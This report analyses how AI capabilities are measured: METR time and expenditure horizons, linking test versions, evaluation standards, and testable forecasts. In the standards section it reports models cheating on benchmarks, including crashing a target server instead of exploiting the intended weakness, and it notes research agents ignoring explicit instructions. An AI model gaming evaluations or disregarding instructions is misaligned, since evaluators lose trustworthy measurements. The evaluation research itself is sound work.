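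Automatic scoring is only part of the reason agents do better on tests than at work. In OpenAI's field data, agents succeeded at only 25% of inference code tasks, even though a program can often test such code. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which are much harder to score automatically. Inference code presumably has to work with a large existing system and run efficiently, so an agent can write reasonable code and still fail.

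The field data also leave out some of the work that is hardest to judge. OpenAI's September analysis dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes, and researchers rarely asked agents to do high-level planning, so success rates across all AI research would probably be lower than those OpenAI published.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR tried to cover some of the missing work in its November update. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, a model designed a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the design. In another, the model scored philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a program can check, so they are more like deciding which experiment to run or whether a colleague's reasoning is sound.

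Models fell short on both tasks, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but the models are improving. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own researchers. Verbal grades like these can show improvement but not a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

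A test of complete research projects had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which a Princeton-based team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

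The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly gave up on them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. These limitations can't explain everything, because the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how to use their time and how long the papers could be. Better elicitation might well get agents to use the budget they left unspent, but it is less clear that it would teach them when to abandon an idea.

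OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

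These are a few people's recollections of who came up with which idea, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Still, one of the researchers said he had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

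## Which units and evaluation rules could evaluators share?

OpenAI and METR both express AI ability in hours of human work, but they may estimate those hours for different kinds of people, which could distort comparisons of their results by up to a factor of ten. Other evaluators use different units. If all evaluators shared units and rules for producing a number, more of their remaining disagreements would be about AI rather than how to measure it.

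No unit suits every danger:

| Unit | What it needs | Where it fails | Dangers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Skilled people to time on each task | Long tasks, which few people have done; work where human time doesn't predict AI success | Cyberattack, AI research |
| Index points | Many systems with results on overlapping tests | Equal steps may not be equal gains; an average hides a jump in one skill | None directly, but useful for the general pace of progress |
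| Uplift ratio | People doing the same task with and without AI | Slow and expensive; very noisy if few people succeed | Biology, help for novice hackers |
| Months behind the best system | Release dates and a test that both systems took | Depends on the test and on how fast the leader is moving | Spread of any dangerous skill to open-weight models |
| Dollars | Cost of AI runs, and a price for human labour or for harm | Very sensitive to the assumed price; changes when AI gets cheaper | Cyberattack, AI research |

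Evaluators who agree on a unit can still define it differently. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses METR's data but defines a model's horizon as the longest task at which it is more reliable than METR's human participants, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. By this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the difference probably arises because the new horizon is the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. When two curves are nearly parallel, a slight improvement in the model moves that point a long way.

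Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports an "affordable" horizon, which counts a success only if the AI's cost is below a set fraction of the human cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. One curve gives the chance that the AI passes a task of a given length, and another gives the chance that a pass costs less than the cap. Multiplying them gives the chance of an affordable pass, and the horizon is the longest task length for which this is at least 50%. For example, if a model passes 70% of tasks of some length and 80% of those passes are affordable, the product is 56%, so that length meets the threshold. Three teams could therefore all report horizons in hours from the same runs and publish three different trends.

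### METR's expenditure horizon

The most developed proposal for measuring in dollars is the "expenditure horizon", which METR (2026) introduced in July. It is the budget at which spending on an AI agent alone would produce the same improvement as spending on people alone. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

The measure requires a problem with a numerical result to improve. METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

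Let $A(E)$ be the percentage improvement an agent achieves by spending $E$ dollars, and let $c$ be the cost of a 1% improvement by people. The expenditure horizon $E^*$ is the budget at which the two are equal:

$$A(E^*) = \frac{E^*}{c}$$

The right-hand side is a straight line because METR found that each recent improvement had cost people about the same amount. The agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens. METR compares this to picking apples from only the low branches, where a second pass over the same tree yields little.

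To estimate $c$, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates for those six records were 37% too low in total, so METR scaled up its estimates for every record and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

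It then gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record, a training run of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps the fastest of many attempts will keep some lucky ones. Both models therefore had expenditure horizons of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a confirmed improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

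The project's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped the training run as soon as the model being trained touched the target. METR puts the total human effort on the project at about $250,000, so agents working alone had contributed very little by comparison.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

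| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Improvement by Opus 4.8 at its horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.1% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.4% |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest cost the two models' ranking reverses. METR argues that the improvement at the crossing is more stable than the horizon. The last column supports this for the two higher costs, but not for the lowest. METR thinks its $2,500 figure is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out background thinking and earlier research. One contributor put his background work at 500 hours over a year, nearly a third of METR's estimate for everyone's work on all 82 records. The true horizons may therefore be longer than METR's.

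The expenditure horizon has two advantages over the time horizon. It gives credit for partial progress, so METR can distinguish between models with fewer runs, and its definition includes the budget instead of leaving it to the evaluator. It also has an unusual ceiling. If an agent's returns stop flattening faster than people's, the curves never cross and the horizon ceases to exist. People would then no longer be the better buy at any budget, whereas a ceiling on most tests only shows that the tasks are too easy. METR notes that if people lost this advantage throughout frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

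So far the measure covers one small problem with quick, cheap checks, and METR doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on it. It also leaves out people working with AI, which is how most AI research is now done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had not tested the newest models even in July, so the range of $0 to $3,300 works better as a baseline for later measurements than as a description of current AI.

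### Seven systems with both measurements

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the measurements. It covers public evidence on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

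This is a problem for forecasts that convert time horizons into computing power, as the AI Futures Project's original method does. Anyone checking such a conversion against this record has only seven data points, none from the newest systems. METR could add more by testing open-weight models, without waiting for companies to disclose anything.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR's time horizon programme. This overstates METR's dominance. The sample has 26 systems with both a 50% and an 80% horizon, which would account for all 52 results, and both horizons for a system come from the same runs. Counting each system once lowers METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose systems partly to compare compute with capability, so the sample was bound to favour METR. Relying on one programme is still a valid concern, because the 26 systems faced largely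 the same tasks and scoring rules, and a mistake in either would affect many results at once. Adding a second programme would therefore be more informative than adding a 27th system.

### When a new version stretches the scale

A new version of a test can change the trend as well as the level. To check for this, an evaluator runs the same systems on both versions and fits a line:

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = a + b \times \log_2(\text{old horizon})$$

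If the slope $b$ is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time does not change. For seven systems that METR measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, Costa found a slope of 1.206. A horizon that doubles on the old version therefore grows by a factor of 2.3, or 1.206 doublings, on the new one.

A doubling time of four months on the old version would become 3.3 months on the new one. Over two years, the measured increase for the same systems would be 64-fold on the old version and 151-fold on the new one. This is consistent with METR's published figures, in which the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days on the old version and 89 days on the new one, a ratio of 1.22.

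With only seven systems, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the new version might barely stretch the scale or might stretch it by almost 40%. The uncertainty follows from the formula for the slope's standard error:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how far the systems scatter around the line, $s$ is how widely their old horizons are spread on the logarithmic scale, and $n$ is the number of systems. Costa's interval implies a standard error of about 0.07. With so few systems, the slope has to differ from 1 by about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25, for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

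Even a 10% stretch matters, because it would turn the 64-fold increase into a 97-fold one. To have the same chance of detecting this smaller distortion, the evaluator needs a standard error of about 0.034, slightly less than half the present one. Because the error shrinks with the square root of $n$, that takes more than four times as many systems. Costa calculates 31 systems for this pair of tests and 23 for another pair, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning.

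Few evaluators will run 31 old systems on every new version, but according to the formula, doubling the spread $s$ reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of systems. If the shared systems covered twice as wide a range, about ten would be enough. Some should fall in the middle of that range, because the relationship might bend there, as METR's scale does between 2 and 30 minutes.

When evaluators release a new version of a test, they should run both versions on about ten systems, ranging from the weakest that the old version could measure to the strongest, with several in between. METR did not do this for the weakest systems, and instead kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. Including open-weight models would help because evaluators can keep using downloaded copies, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

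The cost would be modest. If ten systems attempted each of version 1.1's 228 tasks six times, there would be 13,680 runs. At $10 a run, AISI's average with a limit of 50 million tokens, they would cost about $137,000, plus the time of the people who check for cheating. By comparison, the Active Site biology trial cost $1.9 million.

Evaluators should also choose the scale for the comparison in advance, because the same scores can show almost no distortion on one scale and a near doubling on another. For six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 using the log odds of the scores, 1.31 using plain percentages and 1.98 using logarithms of the scores.

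### What a standard would have to fix

Linking keeps one evaluator's results comparable over time. To get comparable results, two evaluators also need similar rules, and several bodies have started to write some.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has the widest official backing. Its publisher, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and earlier went by the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first guidance document. It builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 2026.

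*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate standard for company reports on chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts, cover the quality of the report, not the quality of the test.

Hamin and Edelman, two researchers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give the most specific advice on cheating. They searched old test transcripts and found that models had cheated their way to a solution in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks. The figure was at least 4.8% on an internal cyber benchmark, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

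The table compares what a standard would have to settle with what this guidance recommends:

| Rule | What evaluators would have to agree | Existing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks held back from training | Which tasks stay private, and who may see them | The Network: keep questions or answers private to reduce the risk that models have seen them |
| Token budget | One or more fixed budgets | The Network: report how much reasoning effort the model used |
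| Attempts | How many, and whether to count the best, the average or the majority | The Network: run several, and document how they combine into a score |
| Cheating | Whether a run with cheating is a failure, a success or missing | Hamin and Edelman: review transcripts and standardise what each benchmark allows |
| Safeguards | On, off or both | The Network: document and justify the choice |
| Human baselines | Whose performance to measure, and with what tools, time and pay | McCaslin and colleagues: describe the people, how the evaluator recruited them and how they performed |
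| Uncertainty | Which sources of error the range must include | The Network: report standard errors or intervals |

Most entries in the right-hand column would have evaluators document a choice, whereas a measurement standard would have them all make the same one. Two evaluators could report their token budgets accurately and still publish horizons as far apart as AISI's 2 hours and 14 hours. A reader could see why the results differ but could not convert one into the other. Different rules for handling cheating create the same problem, as METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

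But documentation can solve other problems. STREAM asks companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. That would address Zvi's complaint about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. If details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM recommends that the company show them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

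Good elicitation can also conflict with precise measurement. Evaluators who adjust prompts until a model does well will overstate its ability if they use the same tasks for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. That works for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but METR's version 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the split would leave six to nine of them to measure the best models. When hard tasks are this scarce, any split makes the final score less precise.

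The uncertainty rule is also weaker than it looks. Another NIST report uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that better statistical models can often make error margins more precise. But Costa warns that forecasters may assume a narrow margin also covers doubts about the test and its rules.

### Gaps in the guidance, and who must follow it

Existing guidance covers the easiest tests best. The Network's document focuses on automated tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out studies of human uplift and refers evaluators elsewhere for the difficulties of testing agents, although its general advice applies to many agent tests. Cyber ranges and most of METR's tasks test agents, and the main evidence on biology comes from an uplift trial, so the guidance is least complete for the most serious dangers.

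NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft that it opened for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies must use instead of artificial intelligence under a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match.

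None of these documents is binding. NIST and the Network offer voluntary guidance, and STREAM is a proposal that companies can ignore. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest, because signing it, though voluntary, is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Network notes that an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. These are sensible goals, but evaluators with very different token budgets could all claim to meet them.

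ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, also work on AI testing. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a document meant to fit with their current and future standards. The document would help people design tests suited to a particular system, not prescribe a common test. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes a newer NIST draft that similarly offers organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". That may suit a hospital choosing software, but comparing hacking ability across developers and years requires a common test.

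### What thermometers can teach

The history of the thermometer suggests what evaluators would gain by agreeing on all seven rules. In the eighteenth century, instrument makers marked thermometers at two fixed points, melting ice and boiling water, and divided the space between them into equal degrees. People in different cities could then compare readings from mercury thermometers. But an alcohol thermometer marked at the same two points disagrees with a mercury one by several degrees in between, because the two liquids expand at different rates as they warm. Nobody had a better thermometer to check which was right.

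A water thermometer would be worse. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, so the reading would fall as the temperature rose. Water thermometers would all give the same wrong reading. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared many kinds of thermometer and preferred gas thermometers, which agreed best among themselves. Only thermodynamics explained why gas was a good choice, because it defined temperature without relying on any one substance.

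AI evaluators could reach the first of these stages fairly soon. With shared rules, a 16-hour hacking horizon from one laboratory would mean the same as a 16-hour horizon from another, although the measure might still be a poor guide to attacks on well-defended companies. Comparability is still useful, because evaluators cannot tell whether a measure predicts real harm if its meaning changes between studies.

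### One standard or several?

A single standard would give companies one target to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. Companies would have even more reason to do so if laws and release decisions depended on the result.

Keeping test tasks secret helps prevent developers from training their models on them, though developers can still train on similar tasks of their own. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, but it starts with models that process images, not with dangerous capabilities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on a more relevant example, DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes.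 The best models answered about 67% correctly. Scale AI, which developed DualChem with CAISSI, withheld the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

A common standard would also lead evaluators to miss the same things. If they all relied on automatically scored tasks, they would all miss the weaknesses OpenAI found when its researchers gave agents real work. And a fixed protocol goes out of date, as AISI's budget of 2.5 million tokens has.

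These are good arguments against a single test, but not against shared rules. Evaluators can keep several instruments and link them by running the same systems on each. AISI and METR could do this while keeping their tasks private. Having two programmes has already helped in measuring cyberattack capabilities, where AISI and Lyptus worked separately and reached roughly the same estimate of the growth rate.

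The problem of outdated protocols has a similar solution. The Network distinguishes between scoring, which should be the same for every model, and the prompts and settings that produce the answers, which may have to vary because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. Evaluators could therefore test each new model twice. In one run they would keep the tools and token budget fixed from year to year, so that results are comparable over time. In the other they would spend as much as a serious attacker might, to better estimate the present danger. CAISI has already done something like the first run. According to Costa, its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used a fixed set of tools and a controlled token budget, combined results from several tests into one scale, and reported the cost.

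Linked instruments also make training to the test easier to detect. If a company trained a model on tasks like METR's, the model's METR horizon would rise further than its results on AISI's private tasks predict. A single odd result could be noise or a real difference in skills, but if one company's models repeatedly scored higher on the test with public topics than on the private one, evaluators would have good reason to distrust the higher scores.

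## Could shared measurements settle disputes between forecasters?

Shared units and rules would let evaluators compare their results. But forecasters who disagree need to change their minds only if a result could contradict their predictions, and some of the most alarming predictions can't be contradicted. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He gave a date but no probability, so if neither happens by May 2027, nobody can show that he was wrong.

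Comparing probabilities of disaster would do little to settle disputes between forecasters. Suppose one person puts the chance of disaster at 20% and another at 1%. Both expect no disaster, and if none occurs, the odds shift towards the second person by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or 1.24. Forecasters learn much more from predicting something they can measure long before any disaster.

### What a forecaster has to specify

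A forecast about a measured capability is testable if the people who disagree settle five things in advance:

- the instrument, including its version
- the protocol, especially the token budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating
- the date, and whether a company must have released the model by then or an evaluator must have published the result
- what happens if models reach the test's ceiling or the evaluator revises old numbers
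- rival predictions that are far enough apart for the instrument to distinguish them.

Simple arithmetic shows how long the last condition takes to meet. If two people start from the same level and expect doubling times of $d_1$ and $d_2$ months, then after $t$ months their predictions differ by

$$t\left(\frac{1}{d_1}-\frac{1}{d_2}\right)\text{ doublings}$$

If one forecaster expects a doubling time of four months and another expects seven, the gap between their forecasts grows by about 0.11 doublings a month. If the instrument is accurate to within half a doubling, the gap exceeds the error after five months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, or almost two doublings either way on average. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying of that result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With that much error, the same dispute would take about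 17 months to settle.

Waiting can settle a dispute if the terms stay clear. Lee made a bet about autonomous vehicles in 2010 and won it in March 2026. But few AI tests would remain usable for 16 years, and few of the decisions that depend on AI forecasts can wait that long.

Planners also need to say in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI could complete multi-week software projects by itself, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. These are sensible triggers, but they need a protocol too, because Anthropic's staff and an outside auditor could easily disagree about whether AI had "substantially automated" half of the company's research.

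### The panel that expected three and a half hours

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a forecast that meets most of these conditions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The panel also forecast when a model would reach 8 hours.

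| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The doubling times, which follow from the medians and the 1.5-hour starting point, are close to the long-run trend METR published in 2025. Someone who extrapolated the more recent four-month trend would have predicted 6.4 hours.

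On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The best published horizon had doubled in under three weeks, but AI abilities had not necessarily doubled in that time, because AISI had already tested Mythos Preview in April. The forecasters were partly predicting when METR would publish its measurement of a model that already existed.

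Whether the final result exceeds the medians may depend on which version of the test is used. On version 1.1, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes falls just short of the expert and superforecaster medians. Naam reads the same point on METR's chart as 4 hours, which would exceed both, so rounding alone could decide the result. On TH2, the version METR introduced in November, the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week. METR's 50% horizons have been four to eleven times as long as its 80% horizons for the same models, which would put the 80% horizon between 3.7 and 10 hours. The panel's medians were therefore probably too low, unless the question resolves on the old tasks, where models had nearly reached the ceiling.

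One result above the median doesn't show that a panel forecasts badly, because about half of all results should land there. Judging calibration takes many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. But the experts' 2030 date for an 8-hour horizon looks hard to defend. Together with their median for the end of 2026, it implies the doubling time will lengthen from 7 months to at least 29 months. If the TH2 horizon is near the top of the range above, models have already passed 8 hours.

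In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They also foresaw the problem with the instrument, giving only about a 60% chance that METR would publish a comparable figure at all, because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours. A horizon of a working week passes both marks, if TH2 counts as comparable.

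### How to grade a scenario

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised the figure to about 75%.

Such a percentage compares times, not levels. To compute it for one measure, a grader finds the date at which the scenario predicted today's value and divides the predicted time by the time that actually passed:

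$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{months the scenario allowed to reach today's value}}{\text{months it actually took}}$$

Suppose a scenario predicts that the time horizon will grow from one hour to eight in 12 months, doubling every four months. If the real horizon is four hours after 12 months, it has reached the level the scenario predicted for month 8. The pace is therefore 8/12, or 67%, of the predicted pace, even though the level is only half of what the scenario predicted for month 12. The grader then combines the results for several measures.

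At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028. At 75%, it would happen in December 2027. But the scenario's main claim is that AI will speed up AI research, so there is little reason to expect a constant pace.

The combined percentage also depends on which measures the grader includes. Zvi says that the roughly twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, so the pace on that measure is above 100%. For the length of tasks that AI can complete in real research, Naam calculates that the scenario's figure was too high by a factor of more than 100. A reader who sees only the average would miss that the scenario did well on the first measure and very badly on the second. The forecasters deserve credit for grading themselves, but the grade would be more convincing if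 critics had agreed to the list of measures before the results came in.

### Agreeing on numbers and disagreeing about danger

A shared test can settle disputes about how long a task AI can complete, but not about how dangerous that ability would be. Several attempts to bring opposing forecasters together have run into this limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the best-known attempt to settle such a dispute in 2024. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by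 about one.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose that both groups agree that some test result is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each group should then multiply its odds by ten:

| | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 20% | 71% |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 1.2% |

Both groups have learned the same thing from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. It would take several such results, each adding new information, to bring the sceptics near the worried group's starting point. In practice, people also seldom agree on how much evidence a result provides for catastrophe. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which reports a survey by METR and the institute of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters on automated AI research, described significant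 disagreement about what such measurements imply. The biology surveys suggest the same problem, since AI matched top virologists years earlier than most forecasters expected, but this had little effect on later estimates of epidemic risk.

The groups in the 2024 study agreed more on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, for example through a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong.

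In late 2025, some *AI 2027* authors published a joint text with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They also agreed that AI would soon reach the ceiling of most existing benchmarks. This last agreement is useful because it rules out high scores on those benchmarks as evidence for either side.

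Both sides also saw what they had expected in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, while people who expect fast progress could point to the continuing exponential trend.

Better tests need an outcome to which the two sides assign very different probabilities. In a published conversation in 2025, Ajeya Cotra of METR asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be very convincing, because costs tend to fall. Workshops that year collected other proxies, such as records of which tasks companies delegate to AI, or experiments that give AI tools to some teams before others. Such proxies could show when AI will automate AI research. They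 are much less informative about what would happen afterwards, which is the subject of some of the largest disagreements.

Some disagreements have narrowed. The institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the technology of the decade, 8 the technology of the century and 9 the technology of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, leaving it further from the experts' than before. Measurements may have helped the experts and superforecasters converge, but other events in AI during those months may have too.

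### A test that could embarrass somebody

The dispute over real work at OpenAI is a good candidate for a shared test because the two sides disagree about a number and how fast it is growing. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes in October 2026. Suppose Fay expects it to double every 3.6 months, as METR's horizons reportedly do, and Stan expects it to double every 12 months because real work is messier than tests. Fay would then predict a horizon of about 160 minutes in October 2027, and Stan would predict 32 minutes.

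They could test this by measuring how often agents succeed at tasks that would take a person about 72 minutes, which is midway between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale. If the 80% horizon is longer than 72 minutes, agents will succeed more than 80% of the time. To predict the exact rate, Fay and Stan can use METR's logistic curve with a steepness of 0.5, close to what OpenAI's figures for October imply:

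$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln 4 + 0.5\log_2\left(\frac{h}{72}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the 80% horizon in minutes and $P$ is the success rate on 72-minute tasks.

| | 80% horizon | Success on 72-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 16 minutes | 57% |
| Stan's prediction for October 2027 | 32 minutes | 69% |
| Fay's prediction for October 2027 | 160 minutes | 88% |

The test would then work like this:

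1. Fay and Stan choose an auditor whom both trust and whom OpenAI lets see the work. The company agrees in advance that the auditor may publish the number of tasks and successes for each type of work, whatever else it redacts.
2. The auditor takes 1,600 tasks from the October 2026 logs, most of them near 16 minutes long, and measures the starting horizon. If it isn't 16 minutes, the auditor moves the test length in proportion, so that it is always 4.5 times the starting horizon. Fay's prediction becomes a tenfold rise and Stan's a doubling.
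3. In October 2027 the auditor draws 400 tasks of the chosen length at random, with no more than four from any researcher, so that a few enthusiasts don't dominate the sample.
4. Engineers who don't know how the agent did estimate how long each task would take a person already familiar with the project. They also remove requests that nobody could have fulfilled.
5. A task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without human help and a reviewer would use the result as it stands. Reviewers apply the same rules to both samples.
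6. The auditor calculates a success rate for each type of work and averages the rates using the October 2026 mix. If monitoring training runs made up 15% of tasks in 2026, it counts for 15% in 2027, however much of it agents do by then.

With 400 tasks, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about four points either side of the result. Fay and Stan could agree that a result below 84% counts against Fay and one above 76% counts against Stan. A result between 76% and 84% would count against both, because it implies a doubling time of roughly four and a half to seven months. If the agents' success rate stayed near 57%, Stan would be wrong too, since even he expects some progress.

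The exercise would be cheap by industry standards. If engineers paid $150 an hour spent half an hour reviewing each of the 2,000 tasks, the reviews would cost $150,000.

### How the test could fail

Researchers' choice of which jobs to give agents is the hardest thing to control. The frozen mix prevents a shift from inference code to monitoring from looking like progress, but researchers may also learn which monitoring jobs agents handle well and hand over only those. Suppose that within each type of work, agents succeed at 75% of routine jobs and 40% of awkward ones. If the share of routine jobs rises from 50% to 90%, the success rate rises from 57.5% to 71.5%, and Stan's prediction appears to come true even though the agents are no better. To check for this, the auditor could pick a few jobs at random from researchers' plans each month and have the researchers give those jobs to an agent,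 whether or not they expect it to succeed.

A frozen mix also goes out of date. If agents take over monitoring entirely and researchers spend their time on something new, by late 2027 the auditor will be measuring success at a job that has changed. Publishing a second rate based on the current mix would show how much this matters, but only the rate based on the frozen mix should decide between Fay and Stan.

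Rising budgets could help Fay win even if the models don't improve. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Some of that pays for more agents running at once, but some may pay for longer attempts at each task. The auditor should record the cost of every task and rerun some of them at the 2026 budget. Fay and Stan would then know whether they disagree about the agents' skill or about how much OpenAI is willing to spend.

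The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that for AI systems, METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder than its 2-minute ones. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, a small improvement would be enough to raise the horizon from 16 minutes to 32 and make Stan's prediction come true. Passing 72 minutes would be better evidence of real progress, because it is above the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

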